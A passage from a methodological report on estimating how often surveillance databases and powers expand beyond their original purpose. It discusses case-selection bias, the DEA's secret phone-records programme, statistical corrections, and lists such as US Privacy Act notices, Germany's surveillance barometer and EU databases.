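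King, Keohane and Verba turned the objection into a rule that researchers should select cases so that the outcome can vary. If every case has the same outcome, they write, "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about its causes without looking at other cases. They also discuss the milder problem of a sample that covers only part of the range of outcomes. In their example, a business student wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries, but looks only at graduates who earned at least $100,000. Each course adds about $10,000, but the student would estimate $5,000 from this sample.

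This debate is mostly about causes, but a sample that understates a cause's effect can overstate how often the outcome occurs. The student underestimates the effect of accounting courses, but anyone who used the same sample to estimate how many graduates earn $100,000 would get 100%. A collection of function-creep cases could likewise lead readers to underrate a cause of creep and greatly overrate how often creep occurs.

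Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted much of the warning but thought rejecting all single-outcome studies went too far. Such studies can rule out explanations, because a factor missing from one case with the outcome can't be necessary for it. They can also suggest new explanations, and researchers can combine them with reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. When little is known about an outcome, closely studying one or two examples may be more productive than a broad comparison by someone who doesn't understand the subject well enough to measure it.

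The Danish police DNA database illustrates both uses. Officers were using it in burglary cases years before parliament changed the law, which shows that a database can expand without new legislation. The case also suggests an unexpected cause, the new laboratory technique, but it doesn't show how many other police databases had similar techniques and legal gaps and did not expand.

Collier and Mahoney concluded that tracing the steps inside a case cannot overcome selection bias, because the case remains unusual however well the researcher understands it. They add that people who study extreme cases tend to find complicated, particular explanations and may then overestimate how widely these apply.

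Collier and Mahoney's discussion of military deterrence is the closest parallel to function creep. Alexander George and Richard Smoke had published a large study of American attempts to deter opponents, nearly all of which had failed. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that readers met almost nothing but failures in hundreds of pages: "The cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb." Successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to write about, so a success rate taken from a list of crises will be too low. Collier and Mahoney defend George and Smoke because their study asked why failures take different forms. But they also found a couple of places where George and Smoke began testing deterrence theory in general, which their cases could not do. Writers make a similar mistake when they describe several expansions well and then claim that systems "invariably"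 expand.

A study that includes cases without function creep needs a rule for choosing them, because almost anything could count as one. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes including only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Anonymous rainfall readings, for example, are unlikely ever to become a police tool. If 30 of 100 databases expanded, adding 200 sets of rainfall readings would lower the rate from 30% to 10% without improving the estimate of how often surveillance systems expand.

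The principle needs care when the aim is to estimate a base rate. Suppose 40 of the 70 narrow databases stayed narrow because their founding laws required officials to delete all names within a week. A coder might say that expansion was impossible in those 40, drop them, and report 30 out of 60, or 50%. Dropping them may be reasonable for a theory about why officials expand databases, but it removes the most useful evidence for a legislator deciding whether to write such a deletion rule. Coders also have to use what was known at the start to judge whether expansion was possible. Otherwise they can dismiss every system that stayed narrow as one that could never have expanded, and the rate will reach 100%.

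### How do studies of function creep choose their cases?

*It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) discusses why function creep happens in police DNA databases and how to control it. Its main case is Norway's database, which had expanded considerably in September 2008. It also draws on England and Wales, whose database was regarded as world-leading and a possible sign of where others were heading. Both choices suit an article about how creep works, but they are a poor basis for estimating its frequency because one database had recently expanded and the other was considered ahead of the rest.

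Choosing a leader also assumes that the others will follow and that the leader will keep expanding its system. A few years later, Britain partly changed course. In *Was this an ending*, Skinner and Wienroth describe the destruction of about 7,753,000 samples associated with the UK's police DNA database, which a minister reported to Parliament in December 2012 as a step towards implementing the Protection of Freedoms Act. This removed biological material that could have been used for new purposes, although it was not the reverse of function creep, because destroying samples doesn't narrow a database's official purpose. A reader who knew only about the expansions of the 2000s would not have expected it.

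Bøge and Lauritsen studied a database that Bøge already knew well from writing a dissertation on it. This is normal, and Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists quite commonly admit to choosing their cases for largely practical reasons. Choosing cases for convenience can cause bias, though it doesn't have to. King, Keohane and Verba describe a researcher who studies protest movements in Czechoslovakia and Poland because she knows Czech and Polish, and so leaves out Hungary, the only one of the three countries without a large national movement.

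Bøge and Lauritsen come closer than most to including cases with different outcomes, since one of their two stories is about an expansion that stalled. Even so, they learned the story of the burglars through a police success. The police on Bornholm publicised their method in early 2001, after a suspect's DNA matched four unidentified traces and the investigation led to 44 charges of burglary and theft. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined. If the first few comparisons had found nothing, the officers might have quietly given up, and a historian would have been much less likely to hear about the method.

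Norway's newborn screening programme tests a few drops of blood from each baby for serious illnesses. In 2018, parliament allowed researchers to use the stored samples for epidemiological studies unrelated to the screening. *Scientific citizenship's youngest domain* (2021) argues that this was function creep, with little involvement from ordinary citizens. Norwegians now have to choose at sixteen whether to stay in this research. The article also describes a possible second expansion, in which researchers would report medically useful findings to the people who gave the samples. Under the coding rules for purpose expansion, the 2018 decision clearly counts as a new aim. But the programme became the subject of an article about function creep because of that decision, so the case was certain to count as an expansion before anyone coded it.

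A large sample of people can hide that a study covers only one system. For *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) interviewed people in New Jersey and systematically analysed the criminal records of 104 residents, from both public and private sources. Records that courts and police create to process cases end up in commercial background checks and risk scores, and Lageson found incorrect, misleading and unknowable data in them. The 104 residents are good evidence of how this reuse affects people, but 104 or 10,000 residents would add only one system to a base rate, and that system had already expanded.

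These four studies are not a random sample of the literature either. A proper audit would draw function-creep articles at random and record how each author chose the system, whether its expansion was already known, and whether the author looked at any comparable system that had stayed narrow. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Few empirical studies existed when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017, so an auditor then would have had few to sample.

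Random selection would not help much in a new study of only two or three databases. King, Keohane and Verba show why with three cases whose outcomes are high, medium and low. Of the three possible pairs, two leave out either the high or the low case. It would be better to pick one database that expanded and a similar one that did not. Random selection becomes valuable when the sample is large, and estimating a base rate requires a large sample anyway.

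### The dispute over emergency powers

Lawyers have had a similar argument about whether governments keep the powers they gain in a crisis. The argument uses the image of a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. On this view, each emergency adds powers, and they do not return to their earlier level when it ends.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticise this idea as part of a larger argument against the view that courts should enforce constitutional rules as strictly in an emergency as at other times. They doubt that the concept of a ratchet is clear, that any institutional mechanism would produce one, and that people simply come to prefer whatever powers they have got used to. They also ask whether a ratchet towards more state power would necessarily be bad, and consider the possibility of a ratchet towards more liberty.

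The claim that surveillance powers ratchet upward requires some force that makes them easier to grant than to withdraw. The difficulty of repealing laws is not enough, because laws are also difficult to pass. The same inertia that protects a new power after a crisis protected the old limits before it. An agency's interest in defending its new staff and budget is one plausible force, but proponents still have to show that such forces usually prevail.

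Vermeule (2008) concedes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, as the historical claim holds. The question, he writes, is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. In an earlier reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggested that mainstream support for emergency measures may simply reflect a new assessment of the risks, because people who have just learned that an attack is more likely than they thought may reasonably want more security.

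There are three separate claims here: that powers grow in emergencies, that they stay after the emergency ends, and that they are excessive. A list of crises and the laws that followed them supports the first. Testing the second requires tracking every emergency power, including those that lapsed and that few people now remember. If governments adopted 40 such powers and 10 were still in force twenty years later, lawyers would be arguing about the 10. King, Keohane and Verba describe the same problem in the history of states. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so a historian who compares France, England and Spain is studying only states that survived, although most of the units disappeared.

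The criticism doesn't show that emergency powers usually lapse. Collecting repealed laws to refute the ratchet selects by outcome just as much as collecting permanent ones to prove it. The analogy with function creep is also imperfect, because a power can become permanent without gaining a new purpose.

### Do known causes make a rate unnecessary?

Believers in function creep can reasonably reply that if we understand why databases expand, we may not need to count them, just as we don't need to count collapsed bridges to know that rust weakens steel.

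The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh provided much of the material for such a reply in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). In one of his examples, a city installs street cameras to deter crime and doesn't keep the recordings for long. Once the city has the cameras, it only has to pay for archiving and face recognition to get the full system, so some voters who opposed that system because of its price may now support it. Volokh also describes how people take the existence of a law as evidence that its policy is right, and how they let small changes pass because each seems too minor to fight.

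These mechanisms are believable, and the first applies directly to databases, where collecting the data is often the expensive part. But Volokh calls something a slippery slope if one decision materially increases the probability that others will later make a second, unwanted decision. An increase from 2% to 6% would fit that definition, and so would one from 30% to 90%. We can't tell which we are dealing with from the mechanism alone.

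For a new use to take hold, an agency also has to want the data, the software has to work, the law has to permit the use or a majority has to change the law, and the courts have to let the use stand. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, an attempt has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of success. But agencies can try again, and the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. The same causes can therefore make expansion unlikely or likely, depending on how often officials try.

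Geddes's study of labour repression shows how far convincing mechanisms can go beyond the evidence. Scholars had offered several reasons why controlling workers should help an economy grow. One was that it attracts foreign investment, another that an export strategy needs cheap and disciplined labour, and a third that the move to heavier industry requires people to consume less. All are plausible, but the relationship they were meant to explain disappeared in the larger sample. Geddes notes that a two-variable test can't disprove the hypothesis, and that the relationship might return after controlling for other factors. But the scholars had found their mechanisms by studying fast-growing countries, just as students of function creep usually find theirs by studying systems that expanded.

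Mechanisms still help a forecaster decide which past systems resemble a new one and where a safeguard might work. For example, if the problem is that data is easy to reuse, deleting it early makes reuse harder. Mechanisms can also yield a frequency when someone has measured their parts. An engineer can predict when a rusting bridge will fail because other engineers have measured how fast steel corrodes and how much load it bears. For databases, someone would have to measure how often agencies ask for a new use and how often they get it. That means finding the requests that a ministry turned down, many of which will be recorded only in a letter in a file.

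## Could the record understate creep?

Officials can keep a system's expansion secret, make it through a technical change that few outsiders follow, or let it grow one request at a time until nobody can say when it began. A researcher who codes the system from public sources will then mark it as narrow. If this happens often, the record could understate how many systems expand, even though writers prefer to cover expansions.

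### The DEA's secret phone records

From 1993 to 2013, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) secretly collected records of billions of phone calls from the United States to other countries. The fullest account is *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Attorney General William Barr approved the programme in January 1992, and the DEA sent phone companies the first subpoenas in 1993. Each record gave both phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and how the company billed it. The records didn't include what anyone said or the subscribers' names.

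The DEA relied on 21 U.S.C. § 876(a), a section of the federal drug laws that lets it demand records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation without asking a court. It normally used this power to get records about a particular suspect, but here it demanded records of all calls to any country it judged to have a "nexus to drugs". USA Today reporter Brad Heath told Democracy Now! in *Blueprint for Post-9/11 Surveillance* that the list grew from one country to as many as 116.

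The longer list only expanded coverage. The purpose expanded when officials began using the database in investigations with no known link to drugs, including some into major terrorism. Robert Patterson, a senior DEA official, told the inspector general's office that before 2006 the unit handling requests took a "very hard line" against searches without a drug link. After that, other federal agencies could sometimes get such searches. The DEA could find no document addressing the decision to allow them.

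Under the coding scheme, this is a new aim because the statute covers drug investigations. It would get a severity of 2, since other agencies received results case by case. The government argued in court that one agency may pass lawfully obtained evidence to another, even for a different use. Even if that makes the searches legal, investigating other crimes is still not part of the statute's purpose. The DEA had also assured the phone companies that only drug law enforcement would use the records.

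The usual ways that surveillance enters the documented record all failed here. The phone companies had little reason to sue, because the DEA paid them to comply and never intended to take an unwilling company to court. Defendants rarely had anything to challenge, because the DEA told agents to keep the search results out of court papers and obtain the same facts again by other means, such as an ordinary subpoena, a practice called parallel construction.

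Congress knew little more about the programme. The DEA briefed four members in 1996 and 1997, then none until 2007. That year, its written answers to a Senate committee indicated that every search was linked to a drug trafficking investigation. The inspector general's office later found that some were not. A senator who judged the programme by those answers would have classified it as narrow.

The programme became public through a case about the trade embargo against Iran. Homeland Security investigators had searched the database for an Iranian phone number and found a call from a number they traced to Shantia Hassanshahi, whom prosecutors then charged with breaking the embargo. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the database and the search were unconstitutional, but still allowed the evidence. The judge also ordered the government to explain the database, according to the later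 ruling in *United States v. Hasston, Inc*.

The order is dated 1 December 2014. The explanation, *Declaration of Robert Patterson* (Patterson, 2015), was at first sealed, but the government publicly filed a redacted version on 15 January 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's order in *Human Rights Watch v. Drug Enforcement Agency, et al* (2015), this was the government's first acknowledgement of the programme. It came about 22 years after the first subpoenas. Journalists had nearly exposed the programme in August 2014, when The Intercept published leaked documents about the DEA's part in collecting and sharing billions of phone records (The Intercept, 2015).

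By January 2015 the programme was already over. Patterson dates its suspension to September 2013, but the inspector general's office, citing DEA documents, gives 5 August 2013, which is probably more reliable. The Justice Department ordered the suspension about two months after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was also collecting phone records in bulk.

Once the programme was public, people documented it quickly. Toomey (2015), of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote about it the next day, and the organisation requested government files within a week. Human Rights Watch sued on 7 April. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represented it, Human Rights Watch dropped the case in December after the government swore that it had stopped bulk collection and purged the only bulk database. Human Rights Watch's *Rare Victory Over Mass Surveillance* (2015) adds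 that the government had kept some results of earlier searches, but so haphazardly that defendants might struggle to learn whether their cases had relied on them.

The inspector general's office concluded that officials had searched the records for non-drug cases "on an unknown number of occasions". The DEA and the FBI said such searches were uncommon. Nobody could check this, because the DEA had never audited the requests and could count the non-drug ones only by going through all of them by hand. Some requests that looked unrelated to drugs may also have had a drug link that the investigator explained by email or in conversation. The office criticised the lack of a proper legal review before the programme began, but did not rule on its legality.

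The office also examined a second bulk collection, of customers' purchases of a particular product, which the DEA ran from 2008 to 2013. In 2013, analysts used this data for investigations into benefit fraud, counterfeit goods and other matters outside drug law. So both of the DEA's bulk collections in the review had expanded their purpose. These two cases can't show how often such collections expand, though, because the office began its review after learning things that worried it.

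Secrecy also hides systems that stay narrow and expansions that fail. In 1999, the DEA and the FBI discussed sharing the whole phone database for an FBI programme unrelated to drugs. The FBI's general counsel raised legal concerns, and the inspector general's office found no evidence that the sharing happened. This attempt would have stayed unknown if the office had looked only for completed expansions. The DEA case shows that a large expansion can stay out of the public record for years, but it doesn't show whether secret systems expand more often than public ones.

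### Public changes that few people notice

Naarttijärvi suggests in the Verfassungsblog essay that safeguard rollbacks, which weaken the limits on a system without changing its purpose, attract less political and public interest because they are intricate and legally technical. For example, a Swedish law of 2007 let the security service monitor people to prevent terrorism and certain other serious crimes if there were "particular reasons to assume" that the person would commit such a crime. In 2015, legislators changed the test to a "significant risk" and set a lower test for members of an organisation that posed such a risk.

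A journalist can report in one sentence that the police may now search asylum seekers' fingerprints. A story about the Swedish change would have to explain the old test, the new one and how a court might tell them apart, and it would have no new agency or use to report.

A small change to a form can roll back a safeguard. Investigators who wanted a search of the DEA's phone records once had to justify it in their own words. A later version of the form let them pick a justification from a list of generic sources, such as a confidential informant. The form still had a remarks box, but the DEA typically accepted a single sentence in it. Almost nobody outside the agency could have noticed the change. Meanwhile, the programme as a whole had become narrower, because the DEA now requested records only for particular phone numbers.

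Rollbacks don't count as purpose expansions, so overlooking them doesn't directly lower the rate of expansion. But if investigators no longer have to explain their searches, auditors have less evidence that could reveal a new purpose.

### Correcting for missed expansions

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for tests that miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. It also works if the "test" is a researcher's judgment, based on public sources, of whether a database's purpose expanded.

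Sensitivity is the chance that a researcher marks an expansion when a database's purpose did expand, and specificity is the chance that the researcher marks none when it did not. Both measure how well researchers classify the systems on their list, whereas detection rates measure how often systems enter the record at all.

The observed rate is made up of real expansions that the researcher found and false alarms. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it:

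observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a researcher finds expansions in 30% of databases, using a method with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.25/0.55, which is about 45%. Out of 1,000 databases, about 455 expanded, and the researcher found 273 of them. The researcher also wrongly marked 27 of the other 545 as expanded, which brings the total to 300.

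The answer depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the observed rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 45% |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |

In the fourth row, the researcher misses 40% of the expansions, but the observed rate is still right because an equal number of false alarms offsets them. In a medical example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, 10% of people have a disease and a test has a sensitivity of 0.8. The observed rate is then right at a specificity of about 0.978, too high below that, and too low above it. So even a researcher who misses many expansions can report too high a rate.

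The formula fails when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the researcher is equally likely to mark a database as expanded whether or not it has expanded. The formula can also give a true rate below zero, as it would for an observed rate of 3% with the original inputs. The statistical consultancy Ausvet explains on its calculator page that a negative result means the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data.

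The inputs in these examples are invented. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the specific application. A sensitivity measured on public registers could therefore be badly wrong for intelligence databases. The formula also cannot add systems missing from the researcher's list, as the DEA's phone database would have been in 2010.

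### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture–recapture is a way of estimating how many cases nobody has found. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

For function creep, the two catches could be a list of expansions from press reports and another from official audits. Suppose journalists found 40 expansions and auditors found 30, with 20 on both lists. Journalists therefore found two thirds of the auditors' cases. If they also found two thirds of all expansions, their 40 cases imply a total of 60:

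estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different expansions, so about 10 of the estimated 60 are still unknown. Calculating a rate also requires the number of systems. If there are 200, the known expansions give a rate of 25% and the estimated total gives 30%.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Suppose journalists found 40 of 100 expansions. If auditors independently found 30, 12 would be expected to appear on both lists, and the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. But if the auditors got some of their cases from the newspapers, 20 might appear on both, and the estimate would fall to 60. If they got all 30 that way, the estimate would be 40, which would wrongly imply that the journalists had found every expansion.

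Even lists that don't draw on each other can result from the same event. Snowden's disclosures, for example, prompted a wave of reporting on phone surveillance and also helped prompt the inspector general's review of the DEA. Some expansions may also be so secret that neither journalists nor auditors could find them, and the estimate leaves these out.

Redaction can cause the opposite error by hiding matches between sources. The public version of the 2019 review left out the programmes' names. One of the programmes was Hemisphere, in which a phone company searched its own call records for the police. The press had already written about Hemisphere, but a researcher might not have recognised it in the review. If redaction hid 2 of the 20 matches in the example, the estimated total would rise from 60 to about 67.

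### Which bias is larger?

Writers prefer to document databases that expanded, which raises the recorded share of expansions, while hidden expansions lower it. Suppose there are 1,000 databases and writers have documented 250, of which 100 visibly expanded, for a recorded share of 40%. The true rate could be anywhere from 10%, if those 100 are the only expansions, to 100%, if every other database expanded in secret. Without further evidence, the 40% could be too high or too low.

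Plausible limits on the two biases narrow the range of possible rates, but may not settle whether the record overstates or understates creep. If writers are twice as likely to document a visible expansion as a database that looks narrow (a recording ratio of 2), visible expansions make up 25% of all databases. If only half of all expansions are visible (a sensitivity of 50%) and there are no false alarms, the true rate is 50%.

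| Recording ratio | All expansions visible | Three quarters visible | Half visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 53% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 19% | 29% |

If we knew only that half of all expansions were visible, we could not tell whether 40% was too high, because the true rate could be 80%, 50% or 29%, depending on the ratio. Knowing only that the ratio was 2 would not be enough either. The two biases would cancel out if 62.5% of expansions were visible, and 40% would be too high only if more were visible.

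The direction of the bias is clearer when nearly every documented system expanded. If the recorded share is 95%, hidden expansions can make it at most five points too low, but selection can make it far too high. Someone who reads only the literature on function creep sees a record like this. Documented expansions as a share of all systems, documented or not, still give a minimum for the true rate, unless some of them are false alarms.

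Audits could measure both biases. Suppose public sources suggest that 300 of 1,000 databases expanded and 700 didn't. Auditors draw 100 at random from each group and examine the search logs. They confirm 95 of the apparent expansions and find hidden expansions in 20 of the other 100. Scaled up to all 1,000 databases, that makes 285 visible and 140 hidden expansions, for an estimated true rate of 42.5%, give or take about six points of sampling error. The public sources' sensitivity is 285/425, or 67%, and their specificity is 560/575, or 97%. Checking which audited databases appear in the literature would then give the detection rates.

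The logs have to record why officials searched. The inspector general's office recommended that auditors regularly trace a sample of DEA requests back to the investigations they came from. The DEA said that since June 2017 it had been able to count drug and non-drug requests separately under the successor programme. With such counts for the 1990s and 2000s, the office might have been able to say how common non-drug searches were.

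Auditors also need access to records, and researchers need to see the auditors' findings. The DEA delayed or withheld documents during a substantial part of the Justice Department inspector general's review. The inspector general's office did not post the fuller version of that review, with much more about Hemisphere, on its website until March 2025, after the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a freedom-of-information appeal.

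For secret systems, someone with clearance would first have to draw up a list to sample from. After Snowden's disclosures, the deputy attorney general's office set out to identify the bulk collections within the Justice Department, an effort that could have produced such a list. When the inspector general's office asked which bulk collections the DEA had run with its subpoenas since 2008, the DEA itself named two.

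## What do complete lists of systems show?

A list of systems can show how often they expand only if it includes systems regardless of what later happened to them. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. If a law makes agencies announce every new database in an official gazette, the gazette is a sampling frame, because it includes databases that keep their original purpose as well as those that police later start searching. A campaign group's file of broken promises is not a sampling frame, because it includes only databases that expanded.

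It also helps if the list is old. Someone who starts from today's databases and traces their history will miss the ones that governments have abolished. It is safer to take an old list, such as one from 1995, and find out what happened to every entry.

The United States and Germany each have a list that covers much of what their governments openly collect or may collect. Neither list includes a rate of expansion, but both give an idea of what counting expansions would involve.

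### US Privacy Act notices

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to publish a "system of records notice" for each set of personal records that the Act covers. *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) explains that the agency states in each notice what it collects, about whom and why, and who outside the agency will see the records. The Office of the Federal Register compiles the notices every two years. According to *Privacy Act Issuances*, a guide on the government's publishing site GovInfo, the compilations from 1995 onwards are online in a format that software can process. A researcher can therefore compare a notice from 1995 with its latest version to see which purposes and users the agency has added.

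At the end of 1976, federal agencies already had 6,753 systems with 3.85 billion records about individuals, according to *Agencies' Implementation of and Compliance With the Privacy Act Can Be Improved* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO found three systems that agencies had failed to publish. Researchers who want a smaller job could begin with the 28 systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists in *Privacy Act Systems of Records*. The Federal Privacy Council has worked with 18F, a government technology team, on a dashboard for searching the notices.

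The most useful part of a notice here is its list of "routine uses", which are types of disclosure outside the agency that are supposed to be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records. To add one, the agency has to publish a notice and let the public comment, so every addition has a date. The World Privacy Forum's *Updating the Privacy Act of 1974* (2021), a proposal to replace the Act, describes how routine uses multiplied as agencies came to treat publishing the right notice as enough to establish compatibility. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 60 routine uses for its patients' medical records.

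Some of those 60 may have been there from the beginning, so 60 is not a count of expansions. They also differ greatly in severity. One lets staff give information to telephone operators who help deaf people make calls, and would score 0 or 1 on the coding scheme's severity scale. Another lets the department help any other federal agency detect fraud in that agency's own programmes. It would score 3, because patients could face penalties unrelated to their treatment.

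In 1977, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare began Project Match, which compared the records of people on welfare with those of federal employees, on the premise that anyone on both lists was doing something improper. People disagreed about whether this was "compatible" with the purpose of the employees' records, and in 1988 Congress amended the Privacy Act to regulate such matching. A coder can count Project Match as a new purpose without settling the legal question, because the government did not keep personnel files to find welfare fraud.

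A notice that was too broad to begin with is harder to code. The World Privacy Forum quotes a routine use, covering all the Central Intelligence Agency's record systems, that lets the agency give a record to "other appropriate recipients" whenever a lawful government activity requires it and the agency's chief lawyer considers it legal. Hardly any later disclosure could go beyond that, so a coder who relied on the notices would mark every CIA system as narrow indefinitely. A federal commission found in 1977 that some agencies had written their existing disclosures into their first notices, whether or not they were compatible. *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) calls the routine-use exception a loophole. The exception also hides expansions from a count, because disclosures written into the first notice become part of the baseline.

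Standard clauses cause the opposite error. On 31 December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security added the same routine use, on disclosures to the Treasury, to a series of its systems (DHS, 2025). The White House budget office supplied the wording. Counting each amended system separately would record many expansions, although officials had made one decision. Amendments can also remove uses. When DHS revised the notice for its immigration officers' records of searches, arrests and seizures, it modified the system's purpose and added categories of people, but also deleted some routine uses.

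Changes to SAVE, a system that other government bodies use to check people's immigration status, are easier to classify. In October 2025, DHS published a notice that changed the system's stated purposes, the people it covers, the records it holds and its routine uses. The immigration agency had already announced in May that SAVE was a single source for verifying both immigration status and US citizenship nationwide. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objected that officials had been linking records in the new way since May, even though the new routine uses were not due to take effect until 1 December. A coder who dated the expansion by the notice would be about half a year late. A federal court later vacated the modified system and its notices. The expansion still counts as an event, but it gets an end date if the ruling stands.

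The frame also has gaps. The Act covers only records that an agency actually retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. The 1977 commission pointed out that this excluded many files in which officials could easily find somebody by searching for characteristics. The Act also treats a large department as a single agency, so one part may not need a routine use to pass records to another. Immigration officers and airport security, for example, both belong to Homeland Security.

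Compliance is uneven too. GAO's *Privacy Act* (2003) surveyed 25 agencies and found that only a limited number of their systems held personal information outside the Act. But GAO estimated 71% compliance with the duty to ensure that information is accurate, complete and up to date before disclosing it to outsiders. That duty concerns the records, not the notices, but incomplete compliance with it is a reason to doubt that agencies always follow their published notices. European regulators largely agreed that the declarations in their own registers were a very poor guide to what organisations did in practice, according to a 2002 study that the World Privacy Forum quotes. The EU dropped the general duty to register when it replaced its data protection law.

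A rate from the US notices would still be much better than one from the literature. Suppose researchers draw 200 systems at random from the 1995 compilation, follow them for ten years and find 600 new routine uses, 450 of which are standard clauses. If the other 150 belong to 50 systems, the ten-year rate is 50/200, or 25%, give or take six percentage points. The raw average of three new uses per system would have made it look as if every system had expanded. The World Privacy Forum thinks a complete analysis of the current routine uses would fill hundreds of pages or more, so a sample is attractive.

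### The German surveillance barometer

The German list contains legal powers instead of databases. Its origins go back to 2010, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the retention of everyone's telephone connection data and held that the state must not record everything citizens do with their freedoms. Lawmakers therefore had to consider existing data collections before adding another. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel concluded that someone should draw up a single account of all surveillance powers. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg later tried to do so, and its project page, *Periodic Surveillance Barometer for Germany*, describes the result as the first instrument of its kind anywhere.

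In *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*, Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022) proposed a model that sorts surveillance into 14 categories, from telephone content to bank accounts, and measures each type of access by its severity and volume. They left out video surveillance and, for the time being, police databases. Writers on function creep discuss those systems most, so the 2022 version would have been a poor basis for counting cases of it.

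The German government commissioned a fuller study in 2024. The researchers found 3,228 powers and variants of powers, according to heise online's *Monitoring*, a news report on the results. They scored each one on 18 criteria taken from the Constitutional Court's case law, and *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* explains the calculation. Nine criteria, such as how private the information is and how secretly officials collect it, make up a severity score. The other nine, such as the need for a judge's approval, make up a mitigation score. Both scores run up to 10, and the intensity of a power is:

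intensity = severity × (1 − 0.15 × mitigation / 10)

A power with a severity of 6 and a mitigation score of 5 has an intensity of 6 × 0.925, or 5.55. Perfect safeguards could lower the score by only 15%, because the researchers didn't want a secret search of somebody's computer to score the same as a routine request for a customer's details. They plan to multiply intensity by a frequency score, also from 1 to 10. The frequency scale is logarithmic because officials use some powers a few times a year and others millions of times.

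The barometer measures the amount of surveillance, and a change of purpose barely affects it. The aim of a measure has a weight of 1 out of 31 in the severity score. If that score is a weighted average, as the published weights imply, moving the aim from the mildest rating to the most serious adds 9/31, or about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Extending a power from terrorism to petty theft would also lower the legal threshold, which makes up a quarter of the mitigation score. For a power with a severity of 6, the largest possible drop in that threshold adds another 0.2 points.

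The figures on use have the same limitation. *Überwachungsbarometer*, a set of slides by Poscher, shows that German authorities retrieved basic bank account data 72,611 times in 2005 and 939,488 times in 2018, a thirteenfold rise. We can't tell from the totals alone whether the same officials made more requests or new ones gained access, but the breakdown by user helps. In 2018 the police made 9% of the requests, and bailiffs and miscellaneous authorities, counted as one group, made 64%. Bailiffs, who enforce private debts, gained access in 2013, when the total rose by 43%. A coder could find this new user and its new aim in the law without any figures on volume.

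Most of the volume figures are missing. The intelligence services cited secrecy and gave the researchers no data, and many police systems don't record which legal power an officer relied on. For now, the barometer measures only intensity. *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that most powers fall into a broad middle range of severity. Poscher adds that public debate can easily overstate or understate the risks. For example, secret online searches of computers cause a lot of concern, but few people notice how rarely the police carry them out.

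In 2026 the institute put a searchable version online, which contains 5,256 powers and reflects the law at the end of 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026). A single paragraph of police law can contain several variants of a measure, so the total depends on how finely the researchers divide the text. The difference of 2,028 between this total and the earlier 3,228 is therefore not a reliable count of new powers. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* itself gives the earlier number as some 3,500.

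The online version could still become a good frame, because the institute plans to update it every year. A coder could follow each power from the 2025 edition and note when lawmakers add a crime, an agency or an aim to it. That would produce a rate of expansion for powers, but somebody would still have to match the powers to databases.

### Six central EU databases

Some families of surveillance systems are small enough to count every system in them. The counts below for three such families are this report's own, based on public laws and events, and don't come from a published study.

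The EU has founded six central databases for borders, migration and criminal justice:

- the Schengen Information System, with alerts about wanted people and stolen objects
- Eurodac, with asylum seekers' fingerprints
- the Visa Information System
- the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings
- ETIAS, for travel authorisations
- ECRIS-TCN, an index of non-EU citizens with criminal convictions.

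The period for each database runs from its founding law to the end of 2026. An event is a later law that gives the database a new purpose or user.

Three of the six systems have had such an event. In February 2005, the Council gave Europol and Eurojust, the EU's body for cooperation between prosecutors, access to the Schengen system. The visa system's event was the 2008 decision on police access. Eurodac opened in January 2003, and a law of June 2013 gave police access to it from July 2015.

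So the share is 3 out of 6, or 50%. But the three databases without an event are also the youngest, founded between 2017 and 2019. All three founded before 2010 had an event. The share evidently depends on how long the databases are observed. It also depends on the exact cut-off, since a ten-year limit counted from Eurodac's opening would miss the law on police access by five months.

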